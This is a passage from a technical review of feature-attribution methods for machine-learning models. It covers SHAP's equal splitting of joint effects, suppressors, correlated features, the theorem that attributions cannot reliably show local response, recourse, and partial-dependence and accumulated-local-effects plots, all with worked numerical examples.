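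With three features, a three-way joint part appears only when the last of the three is added. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the joint part. In general, each feature gets 1/n of a joint part that needs n features. Sarpong and Commey recount a proof that expresses any set of predictions as a weighted sum of simple games. Each game has a value of 1 once every feature in some group has been added, and 0 until then. Features outside the group get nothing because they never change the value. The features in the group are interchangeable and their shares must add up to 1, so the shares are equal. Adding up a feature's shares across the games, using the same weights, gives its Shapley value.

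Dividing a joint effect among its features can lower their rank. If five features jointly add 1 to a score, each gets 0.2, and a sixth feature that adds 0.3 by itself ranks above all of them. A short list of reasons for a refused loan could therefore leave out the combination that mattered most. Oh (2026) adds in *Beyond feature attribution* that people who see only single scores may think the model judges each feature independently. Interaction values avoid this by reporting joint effects separately.

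### Should the shares be equal?

The main argument for equal shares is that the obvious alternatives produce scores that don't sum to the amount being explained. In the blood-pressure example, crediting each feature only with what it does alone gives 0.2 for blood pressure and 0.5 for age, which leaves 0.4 of the patient's 1.1 unexplained. Crediting each feature with everything that would disappear without it gives 0.6 and 0.9, a total of 1.5, because the joint part counts twice. Tan and colleagues call these main effects and total effects, and consider neither the right way to allocate a joint effect.

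The other argument is symmetry. In the drug example, neither feature has any average effect without the other, so there is no reason to give one of them a larger share of the effect.

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, argue that equal shares ignore how a joint effect builds up. In their example, x₁ × x₂² with both features rising from 0 to 1, equal splitting gives each feature ½. Their method breaks each feature's change into small steps and treats every step as a separate player. As the steps get smaller, the shares approach those of Integrated Gradients on the joint part. In the example, the slope along the straight line where both features equal t is t² in x₁ and 2t² in x₂, and integrating these from 0 to 1 gives shares of ⅓ and ⅔.

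They call ⅓ and ⅔ the ground truth, but these shares depend on how the data are coded. If the developer stores the square of x₂ as a feature z, the formula changes from x₁ × x₂² to x₁ × z. Every prediction stays the same, but the same path-based method now gives ½ and ½. Equal splitting gives ½ and ½ under both codings. A path-based split makes more sense if the features change gradually and their measurement scale is meaningful. A category such as having a checking account has no halfway point, so Belahcen and Mussard have to blend the predictions for having an account and not having one.

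In a heart-disease model, they compare a patient without the disease to one who has it. The second patient has higher cholesterol (258 against 240), a lower maximum heart rate, and a heart tracing that changes more during exercise. The part that depends on all three features jointly adds 0.0103 to the model's output. Equal splitting gives cholesterol +0.0034 of this, while their method gives it −0.0044. They call the positive score a sign error and warn that it could misdirect treatment.

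That seems too strong. The joint part is tiny, and the case is a single pair of patients. More importantly, by their own definition the three-way part vanishes if any of the three features returns to its starting value. Putting cholesterol back to 240 would therefore remove the whole +0.0103, which neither +0.0034 nor −0.0044 would lead a reader to expect. (Cholesterol also has effects alone and in pairs, so this isn't the full response either.)

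In most of their other tests, the choice of method made little difference. They took 138 applicants with low scores from a German credit data set and explained how each could reach a good score. Their method and equal splitting ranked the features differently for only 17 of the applicants (12.3%). In a test on handwritten digits, they turned a "1" into a "7" by changing pixels in order of attribution. Their method needed 4 changes to bring the predicted probability of a "7" to at least 50%, and equal splitting needed 5. Both needed 6 to reach 90%.

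The two methods sometimes gave very different scores. For one applicant, having a checking account and a better credit history had a joint effect of about 0.13. Equal splitting gave 0.066 to each, while the other method gave 0.114 to the account and 0.018 to the history. For someone who wants to know what the pair contributed, the 0.13 is more useful because it doesn't depend on how it is split.

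### Tests against models with known contributions

Researchers can check attributions more directly by building a model from separate terms, so they know what each term adds to every prediction. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested SHAP, LIME and three other methods this way. They used 2,000 random formulas with 2 to 1,024 features each, and some formulas had terms that combined two or three features.

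When a term involved several features, Carmichael and Scheirer added up the attributions for those features and compared the sum with the term's true value. The drug model's attributions would pass this test perfectly, because +0.5 and +0.5 add up to the true joint effect of 1. The test therefore measures whether a method gives the right total to a group of features, not whether anyone could tell from the scores that the features act jointly.

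Even by this standard, errors grew as the formulas had more features, more joint terms and more features per term. SHAP did best. It also produced an explanation for 91% of the formulas, while LIME did so for only 39%, mostly because its altered copies included values for which the formula was undefined.

The researchers then trained additive models on real data about house prices, reoffending and home-equity loans. They measured error on a scale where 0 means the attributions are in the right proportions and 1 means they are unrelated to the true contributions. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on these data sets, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. On small images of handwritten digits, SHAP's error was 0.049 and LIME's was 0.253.

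Exact SHAP values would have had no error, because completeness and linearity guarantee the right total for each separate group of features. SHAP's errors must therefore come from shortcuts in the computation, such as replacing the full data set with 100 typical points. LIME scored poorly partly because its coefficients describe slopes near one case, and the test multiplied them by the feature's value to get a contribution. For a curve such as the BMI one, even a perfectly accurate slope would give the wrong contribution.

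*A comparison of methods for interpreting random forest models of genetic association* (Orlenko and Moore, 2021) compares three ways of ranking gene variants in models trained on real data about Alzheimer's disease and glaucoma. The models used a few variants that earlier work had found to act jointly. The variants were ranked by average SHAP value, by a score built into the model, and by permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled among people. For both diseases, all three methods ranked the variant with the largest separate effect first, but their rankings of the variants that acted jointly differed. In the Alzheimer's data, permutation importance put the two members of the strongest pair in second and third place. SHAP put another pair there, and the built-in score put two variants there that didn't form a strong pair.

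To find out which ranking was right, Orlenko and Moore simulated data with joint effects of two or three variants, in eight settings with 100 data sets each. Permutation importance identified the most important variant in 70% to 91% of the data sets, depending on the setting. SHAP did so in 57% to 82%, and the built-in score in 18% to 42%.

They recommend permutation importance on this basis, but the comparison was biased in its favour. They defined the true ranking by shuffling each variant in the formula that had generated the data and counting how many outcomes changed, which is almost how permutation importance itself works. Many of the ranking mistakes may also have been near-ties. When two variants act mainly as a pair, their true effects are about equal, and SHAP gives them similar values because it splits the joint effect equally, so chance can decide which comes first. Even when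 SHAP and the built-in score got the order wrong, they still tended to put the variants involved in the joint effect at the top.

### Features that help only in combination

A feature can also be useless alone but useful in combination even when the model has no joint effect. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes and estimates their body weight as the scale reading minus the weight of the clothes. If heavy and light patients dress alike, clothing weight alone carries no information about body weight, but subtracting it improves the estimate by removing an error from the reading.

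Suppose the average patient weighs 70 kg and wears 2 kg of clothes. A patient who weighs 80 kg and wears 3 kg of clothes has a scale reading of 83 kg. With independent replacement, SHAP gives the reading a score of 83 − 72 = +11 and the clothing a score of −(3 − 2) = −1. Conditioning would usually shrink the clothing's score, but not to zero, because the clothing still matters once the reading is known.

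The −1 accurately describes the model, but it would mislead a doctor who took it to mean that people in heavy clothes tend to be lighter. The formula is a plain sum, so clothing has the same effect on the estimate for everyone. However, a doctor can learn something about a patient's weight from the clothing only if they also know the reading.

Several studies from before 2025 found that attribution methods commonly give suppressors non-zero scores. In simulations with known answers, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and several other methods all failed to identify suppressors as unimportant. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived the scores mathematically for a two-feature classifier. Most of the methods it studied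 gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the two features shared noise.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that advice based on such models may include changing suppressors, which have no effect on the real outcome. In the clinic, a patient who reported heavier clothes would get a lower estimate without losing any weight.

More recent evidence suggests that another factor can matter much more in images. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained neural networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs. One version of the training pictures had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. A second version had the watermark on half of each, so it was no clue, but a network might still do better by recognising the watermark and discounting it, as the clinic discounts clothing. A third version had no watermarks.

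Clark and colleagues measured how often each network ranked a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. The network that had learned to use the watermark as a clue dropped from 92% to 79% on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The network trained on such balanced pictures scored 89% on both sets.

The attributions barely reflected this difference. The researchers applied five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a variant of SHAP, to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. The watermark's area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, even from networks trained without watermarks, and about average importance when it was absent. The watermark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether it had been a clue or balanced in training accounted for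 2% to 3%.

Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges, affects the scores far more than information or suppression does. When they reversed the coding so that darker pixels had higher values, the SHAP variant gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks whose training images included watermarks. This fits the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies a pixel's average slope by its distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, pixels with higher values get larger scores for the same slope.

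The study shows that a high score for a watermark is poor evidence that a network relies on it as a clue, although researchers have often used such scores that way. It does not show that suppressors are harmless. The balanced watermark was only a possible suppressor, and the networks trained with it did equally well on pictures without one. Clark and colleagues also tested only one type of network and used the default settings for each attribution method.

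### Correlated features

In the drug example, taking the drug was unrelated to carrying the variant. Doctors who test for the variant would change that. Suppose that 90% of patients now get the treatment that suits them, while half of all patients still take the drug and half carry the variant. The average score drops from 0 to −0.8. For a non-carrier on the drug, whose score is −1, each feature's attribution shrinks from −0.5 to −0.1. For a carrier on the drug, each rises from +0.5 to +0.9. As doctors match more patients to the right treatment, the drug's attribution shrinks for the patients it helps. Yet the model is unchanged, and stopping the drug would still change either patient's score by 2.

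Independent replacement and conditioning happen to agree in that example. Usually they don't when features are correlated, and each has its own weakness.

Independent replacement combines values that never occur together. Suppose everyone in the clinic with a high BMI has a large waist, everyone with a low BMI has a small one, and the two groups are equally common. A model gives the first group a risk score of 1 and the second −1. Its training data contained no mixed cases, and it happens to give 5 to a high BMI with a small waist and −5 to a low BMI with a large waist.

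For a patient with a high BMI and a large waist, the average score is 0 before any feature is known. Knowing only the BMI gives (1 + 5) / 2 = 3, and knowing only the waist gives (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. Averaging over the two orders,

- BMI gets ½ (3 − 0) + ½ (1 − (−2)) = +3;
- waist gets ½ (−2 − 0) + ½ (1 − 3) = −2.

The patient reads that a large waist lowered their risk score by 2, although every patient's score at the clinic is between −1 and 1. If the developer changed the model's outputs for the mixed cases from 5 and −5 to 1 and −1, every real patient's score would stay the same, but the attributions would become +1 and 0.

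Conditioning gives BMI and waist +0.5 each in both versions, since it never uses the mixed cases. As in Janzing and colleagues' example, waist gets half the credit even in the second version, which doesn't use it. The split depends on how strongly the two features are correlated. If BMI and waist match in only 90% of patients, a patient with a high BMI and a large waist gets +0.6 for BMI and +0.4 for waist. A patient with a high BMI and a small waist gets +1.4 for BMI and −0.4 for waist.

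*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists several defining properties of Shapley values, including that a feature scores zero if it never changes the prediction. But an auditor who used conditioning to check whether a lender's model relies on gender could find a non-zero score for gender even though the model ignores it.

The difference also affects tests of accuracy. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that a version of SHAP designed for correlated features did worse than ordinary SHAP. On the house-price data, its errors were 0.111 and 0.209, compared with 0.001 for the ordinary version. This is probably partly because they measured it against what each term contributed inside the model, whereas conditioning is designed to move credit between correlated features. It also did worse on the random formulas, whose features were independent, so errors in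 estimating the correlations must have contributed too.

When features are correlated, the model itself can spread the effect of one across the others. Tan and colleagues used bicycle rental records that included both the temperature and the "feeling" temperature, which had a correlation of 0.988. They doubled the recorded rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, left the feeling temperature unchanged, and retrained a neural network. The explanations then showed a bump for both features. The bump for feeling temperature is wrong as a description of the altered records, but it may correctly describe the network, because training on two such similar features does little to make a network rely on only one of them.

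Tan and colleagues conclude that correlated features can't be analysed separately. Adding their attributions together often helps. For the patient with a high BMI and a large waist, the pairs of scores were +3 and −2, +1 and 0, +0.5 and +0.5, and +0.6 and +0.4, and each pair adds up to 1. Completeness guarantees this when the model has no other features. When it does, conditioning can also move credit between those features and the pair.

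## Can a reader infer from an attribution how the model would respond to a change?

The patient with attributions of 0.4 for blood pressure and 0.7 for age couldn't tell which of two models the clinic used, or how much lowering their blood pressure would help, though it would help under both models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in general, an attribution doesn't even show whether changing a feature would raise or lower the model's output. Their theorem applies to SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method that satisfies both completeness and linearity.

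### A test for the reader

Suppose a loan applicant is using 50% of her available credit and wants to know whether the model's risk score would rise or fall if she used slightly more. She sees her attribution for credit utilisation and must answer "rises" or "falls", using any rule she likes, including tossing a coin.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical hypothesis test and judge her rule by two probabilities:

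- specificity, the probability that she answers "rises" when the score would rise;
- sensitivity, the probability that she answers "falls" when the score would fall.

Each is a worst case, so specificity refers to the rising model on which her rule does worst, and sensitivity to the worst falling model. An applicant who ignores the attribution can still trade one for the other. If she always answers "falls", her sensitivity is 1 and her specificity 0. If she tosses a coin, both are ½. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution does better than this trade-off:

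specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The same limit applies to other questions about the model's behaviour near a given case. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better decision. They also apply it to testing whether the output is sensitive to a feature at all, for example whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in an X-ray.

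### Bending the model elsewhere

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the applicant but give her the same attribution. Suppose utilisations of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% are equally common and no other feature affects the score. Below 40%, both models' scores rise by 0.25 for each percentage point of utilisation. Between 40% and 60%, model A's score rises by 0.1 per point and model B's falls by 0.1. Above 60%, both scores are flat.

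| Utilisation | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.5 | −6.5 |
| 30% | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +1 | −1 |
| 90% | +1 | −1 |
| Average | −2 | −2 |
| SHAP at 50% | +2 | +2 |

The applicant gets an attribution of +2 from either model, but using more credit would raise her score in model A and lower it in model B. If she answers "falls" with probability h when she sees +2, and "rises" otherwise, she is right with probability h under model B and 1 − h under model A. These probabilities add up to 1, so she can't exceed the limit.

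The developer could also give her any other SHAP value by changing the slope below 40%, without changing how the model behaves near 50%. In both models, her SHAP value is eight times that slope, so reversing the slope to −0.25 would give her a value of −2, and flattening it would give her 0.

Some surveys describe the theorem as a clash between axioms, as if no method could be both complete and linear. That is a mistake, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. The proof uses the two properties together. Linearity allows it to deal with one feature at a time, and completeness then makes that feature's attribution equal to its contribution minus its baseline contribution, which depends on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. An actual clash is the subject of *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can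 be faithful, stable and complete at once. (There, completeness is a property of the ranking and has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

Bilodeau and colleagues need two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range she is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, a single case outside that range is enough. Second, the class of possible models includes ones that combine the behaviour in question near her value with straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models don't. Models that the lender has constrained never to lower the risk score as utilisation rises don't satisfy it either, because the constraint rules out model B.

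The proof applies to SHAP with independent replacement. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditioning, but haven't proved one.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorem is only about worst cases. A rule that gave the right answer for 99% of the models an applicant might encounter would still score zero if it always failed on one rising model. The theorem therefore shows that readers have no guarantee of being right and can't tell from the attribution alone when they are wrong, but it doesn't show that they are usually wrong.

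Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, a reader can reliably tell from the gradient whether the output responds to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for tiny changes because they still depend on distant inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied how often the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in a simple family of one-feature models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where n is at least 2. They drew the coefficient a from a standard normal distribution, required the average of xⁿ over the baseline to lie between ½ and 1, and explained the prediction at x = 1. The signs were opposite for between 25% and 50% of the models.

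For example, suppose n = 2 and the baseline has a mean of 0 and an average x² of 0.75. If a = 1, the slope at x = 1 is 2 − 1 = +1, but the attribution is (1 − 0.75) − 1 = −0.75. The signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

The proof relies on the mean of 0, although the published statement of the result omits this condition. If the baseline is instead the single value 0.75, which meets all the stated conditions for n = 2, the signs disagree for only about 2.5% of models. The result shows that errors can be common in very simple models, but 25% is not a general minimum.

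An attribution's sign can mislead even when the feature's effect never changes direction. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example g(x) = x₁ − x₂² for a person with x₂ = 4, where the slope in x₂ is −8. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, its Shapley value is 13 − 16 = −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, its Shapley value is 28 − 16 = +12, even though raising x₂ lowers the output throughout that range.

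### Experiments with trained networks

Training might produce models that are easier cases than the ones in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular data sets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria, and the age of shellfish) and three image data sets (handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects and animals). For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test cases.

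They measured the model's true local response by making 20 copies of each case and moving one feature up or down by up to 10% of its range. For the recourse task, they checked whether the average output was higher after raising the feature or after lowering it. For the sensitivity task, they checked whether the output varied more than a cut-off that only a fifth of comparable changes exceeded. They then tried to predict these results from the attributions at 40 thresholds, using the signed score for recourse and its absolute value for sensitivity.

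SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The results were similar when the researchers moved the features by 1% to 50% of their range.

However, the recourse results partly reflect a crude way of reading the scores. Even in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value has the opposite sign to its coefficient for people whose value for that feature is below the mean. If people are spread evenly around the mean, a reader who looks only at the SHAP value will therefore do no better than chance at inferring the coefficient's sign. The reader can do better by dividing the SHAP value by the person's signed distance from the mean.

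This probably also explains why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum. The researchers had rescaled each feature to have a mean of zero. With the minimum as the baseline, a feature's distance from it is never negative, so the sign of the score is correct for any linear model.

Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule because other researchers read attributions this way, so the experiments are a fair test of common practice but a weaker test of what a careful reader could learn. The theorem also covers careful readers, because it allows the reader's rule to depend on the person's feature values and on the baseline.

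Another objection is that real models are often simpler than the theorem assumes. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest this is why gradients succeed on some tabular data. If a lender knows that its model is nearly linear, attributions can be a good guide to how the model responds to small changes. But an applicant who sees only the attributions can't tell whether the model is that simple.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central problem and proposes that whoever provides an explanation should also state where it holds. In one example, based on German credit data, a refused applicant is advised to open a savings account and save 100 marks. The card states that the advice holds only as long as the applicant doesn't also open a checking account, and that a change of job could alter the decision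 too. A single score for savings would not convey either condition. The lender has to find such conditions by studying the model itself.

### Running the model again

The most direct way to learn how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model. If the lender's applicant is considering cutting her utilisation from 50% to 45%, one more run at 45% gives the new score.

It takes more runs to rule out a response anywhere in a range. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple procedure that tries random values within the range and reports that the model is sensitive if any of them changes the output. The procedure never raises a false alarm. Its probability of detecting a real response is

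sensitivity = 1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)ᵖ)ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the width of the range, L is the steepest slope the model can have, p is the number of features that vary together, and n is the number of runs.

In the paper's example, ten pixels of a possible watermark can each change by 5%, a 1% change in the output matters, and L is 1. Roughly 20,000 runs then give about a 90% chance of detecting a response. The formula gives five runs for a single feature and about 210 million for 20, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

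These figures are somewhat optimistic because the formula assumes that the model also responds at points on every side of the largest change. If the output moves only when all ten pixels are near their limits, the largest change is in a corner of the range, and the region where the model responds loses about half its width along each pixel's axis. The ten-pixel example could then need about 22 million runs.

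Testing the ten features one at a time would take about a hundred runs even in the unfavourable case, but it would miss a response that appears only when several features change together. This limitation is acceptable for many questions about recourse, because the person has one or two changes in mind.

Computing attributions doesn't necessarily take less computation than running the model on the changed input. For each tabular case, Bilodeau and colleagues computed SHAP from 500 sampled subsets of features and 100 background cases, which can require up to 50,000 runs. Access to the model is a greater obstacle than computation, because applicants and patients usually can't run the model again, although lenders and clinics can.

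### When the best direction switches

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no method that gives each person a single set of scores can be both recourse sensitive and continuous, even with full access to the model. An attribution is recourse sensitive if moving in its direction can get people the outcome they want whenever a change within their reach would do so. Researchers often also want attributions to be continuous, so that similar people get similar advice.

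One of their examples is a website that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. Let d be the background's average brightness minus the person's. Suppose the website requires d² to be at least 1, and users can change d by at most 1 by editing the background.

A user at d = −0.5 has to darken the background, because lightening it can raise d only to +0.5. A user at d = +0.5 has to lighten it. The attribution for background brightness must therefore be negative for the first user and positive for the second. If it varies continuously between them, it must be zero somewhere, and a user at that point gets no advice even though at least one direction would work.

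This result covers every attribution method, including gradients and LIME, but the failure may affect few people. In the example, the gradient for background brightness is 2d, which gives a useful direction of change for every user except those at exactly d = 0. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers fewer methods, but the failure it describes can occur for any person.

Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people several sets of scores, so that a user at d = 0 would learn that both lightening and darkening work. Another option is to give up continuity and point each user to the nearest acceptable picture. This always works, although two users on either side of zero would get opposite advice. That seems a minor drawback when both pieces of advice are correct.

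### Features that guarantee a prediction

In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) use logic to define which features are relevant to a prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would lose the guarantee. Features that belong to no such set are irrelevant.

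In their example, a college uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of questions, to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The tree predicts 1 for every honours student. For the other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for the remaining arts students, and 0 for those who don't study arts. Consider an honours student from an urban home who studies science. Her honours status guarantees the prediction of 1, so her home and subject are irrelevant.

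If all combinations of features are equally common, SHAP assigns 0 to her honours status, +0.08 to her urban home and −0.5 to her subject. Honours status gets zero because it lowers the prediction compared with the average student but raises it compared with other science students, and the two effects cancel. Without honours status, her prediction would drop from 1 to 0, while changing only her home or only her subject would make no difference. A reader who took each score as the effect of changing that feature alone would be wrong about all three.

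The scores also depend on the model's predictions for students quite unlike her. If the predictions for arts students without honours are 3 and 2 instead of 7 and 4, her honours status gets a score of +0.28 and ranks first.

To see how common such problems are, Marques-Silva and Huang examined every possible model with four yes/no features and a yes/no output, except the two that always give the same answer. The most common of the problems they list occurred in more than 99% of the models, and another occurred in 1.9%. None of the models had the complete reversal seen in the college example, where every relevant feature gets zero and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value.

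They conclude that SHAP scores mislead people about which features matter. That is true for a reader who wants to know which features keep a prediction from changing. The zero for honours status is still correct by SHAP's own definition, because it is that feature's average contribution to the difference between her prediction and the average prediction.

In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) propose a repair that keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the value function v(S), which normally gives the average prediction when only the features in S are known. In their main version, v(S) is 1 if those features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. The student's honours status then gets a score of 1, and her home and subject get 0. In general, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

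These scores can be very hard to compute, even for some kinds of model where ordinary SHAP values are easy. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tried a faster version, which applies the usual SHAP software to a yes/no model of whether the prediction stays the same. They tested it on six small decision trees with 112 possible cases in all. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the faster version did so in none. But the trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, and the faster version is not guaranteed to avoid such mistakes. For a model whose output is already yes or no, it differs little from ordinary SHAP.

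The repair also doesn't show which way to change a feature. Scores based on guarantees are never negative, so a refused applicant could learn that her utilisation keeps the refusal in place, but not whether to raise or lower it.

### Reading attributions as facts about the data

SHAP's score of +2 is a correct share for the applicant under both model A and model B, and the method isn't meant to describe local responses. But readers commonly use the scores for other purposes. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect.

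Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. In 42% of the papers, researchers used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data, such as whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome. Another 15% had ambiguous wording. Such conclusions require more than knowing how the model responds near a given input, because the model may not have learned the true relationships.

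To test such conclusions, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features and used a linear formula to decide which to approve. They trained a neural network that predicted the decisions with 86% accuracy, then compared explanations of its predictions for 100 applicants with the true effects. SHAP was no better than random scores at identifying the direction of the features' effects or ranking them by size.

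They repeated the test on 100 simpler data sets with between 3 and 100 independent features and no noise. With more than 20 features, SHAP usually gave the right direction less than half the time, and LIME was right about half the time.

SHAP's poor result can mostly be expected from its formula, since about half of the people in these data sets are below the mean for any feature. When Ragodos and colleagues divided each score in the loan data by the applicant's distance from the mean, the average rank correlation with the true effects rose from near 0 to about 0.6. This correction is right when a feature's effect is a straight line, but it can give the wrong direction when the effect is a curve, as it is for BMI.

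Even in these linear data, the correction left many errors, and it made the directions for marriage and for having a cosigner less accurate. The network itself was one cause of the errors, since explanations improved as the researchers trained it to predict better. But they still contained wrong directions when its predictions were nearly perfect.

Another cause is correlation between features. Married applicants in the simulation were more likely to have a cosigner, and Ragodos and colleagues counted this as part of the effect of marriage. Changing only marital status and rerunning the model would leave that part out, so an accurate description of the model's local response can still be wrong about the data.

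A linear summary of the model's outputs can show the overall direction of a feature's effect better than an attribution does. In simulations with known effects, Kim and colleagues found that such a summary gave the correct sign for every feature with a truly linear effect. It also showed that many features SHAP ranked highly had no clear overall direction. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses about the data, and other methods to test them.

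## Which methods show the shape of an effect and its dependence on other features?

A linear summary gives each feature one overall direction, so it can't represent a U-shaped effect such as that of BMI in the clinic's model. Plotting the model's output at a series of BMI values shows the whole curve. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in how they treat the other features and whether they average over people.

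### Sweeping one feature

A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output as one feature takes a series of values. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains the steps for age. Set everyone's age to 20, leave their other features alone, run the model on all of them and average the predictions. Repeating this for 30, 40 and so on up to 80 gives the curve. For feature i and n people,

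PDᵢ(x) = (1/n) × Σ over people k of f(xᵢ = x, other features as in person k)

Plotting the same sweep without averaging gives each person their own curve. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these curves as "individual conditional expectation" (ICE) plots.

In the clinic's model, BMI has the same effect on everyone, so all the individual curves have the same U shape and differ only in height. The partial dependence curve has that shape too. Either plot shows that a patient with a BMI of 17 should gain weight and one with a BMI of 33 should lose it. Their equal attributions of +0.32 did not show this difference.

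The drug model, f = a × b, by contrast, has a flat partial dependence curve for the drug. With everyone on the drug (a = 1), carriers of the variant score 1 and non-carriers score −1, so the average is 0. With everyone off the drug (a = −1), the scores swap and the average is again 0. The individual curves, however, rise from −1 to 1 for carriers and fall from 1 to −1 for non-carriers.

Goldstein and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained model. They simulated 1,000 cases in which one feature raised the outcome by 5 per unit if another feature was at least zero, and lowered it by 5 per unit otherwise. The partial dependence curve from their boosted trees (a model that adds up many small decision trees) suggested the feature hardly mattered, but the individual curves sloped clearly up or down.

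They also trained a model to predict house prices in areas of Boston. On average, the predicted price fell slightly as the age of an area's homes increased. They shifted the individual curves to start from the same point, which made the slopes easier to compare, and coloured them by the number of rooms. The predicted price tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall in areas with smaller ones.

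If the individual curves are parallel, the feature has no joint effects in the model, at least over the values plotted. The average curve can't show this, nor can it show that the effect is non-monotonic for any individual. For example, half the patients' curves might fall until a BMI of 25 and then stay level, while the other half's stay level until 25 and then rise. The average would then be U-shaped even though no patient's curve is.

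Individual curves show that a joint effect is present but not which other feature is involved, as Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. Colouring the curves by a second feature helps if that feature is the one involved. One can also use a two-feature partial dependence plot, which shows the average output for each combination of two features' values.

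For a single patient, the individual curve is the local response itself, and it needs no baseline.

### When features vary together

Varying one feature while holding the others fixed can produce combinations that no real patient has. In the earlier example, BMI and waist always matched. Changing a small waist to a large one lowers the model's score by 4 for every patient, from 5 to 1 if their BMI is high and from −1 to −5 if it is low. The scores of 5 and −5 belong to mismatched combinations, so one end of each individual curve describes a patient who doesn't exist. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that both partial dependence and individual curves assume independent features.

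Molnar and colleagues add that the problem is worse when the model relies on joint effects. It can also arise with independent features if the sweep uses evenly spaced values. If a few people have extreme incomes, for example, most of the values in the sweep may fall in the gap between their incomes and everyone else's. Using quantiles of the data, such as every tenth percentile, avoids this.

Averaging scores only over people who actually have each feature value mixes in the effects of other features. In the earlier blood pressure model, raising systolic pressure from 120 to 160 adds 0.2 to the score at age 40 and 0.6 at age 70. At 120, a 40-year-old scores 0 and a 70-year-old scores 0.5. If three quarters of patients at 120 are aged 40 and the rest are 70, and these proportions are reversed at 160, the average score is 0.125 at 120 and 0.875 at 160. The difference of 0.75 is larger than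 the effect of blood pressure on any patient because it includes part of the effect of age.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects to avoid both problems. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of people in each.
2. For each person, run the model at the two ends of their own interval, with their other features fixed, and take the difference.
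3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

Nobody's value moves beyond their own interval, so the combinations stay close to real ones if the intervals are narrow. Taking differences for the same person removes the separate effects of the other features. With two intervals for blood pressure, the methods give these changes in score:

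| Curve | From 120 to 140 | From 140 to 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, age 40 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Individual, age 70 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Partial dependence | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Accumulated local effects | +0.15 | +0.25 |

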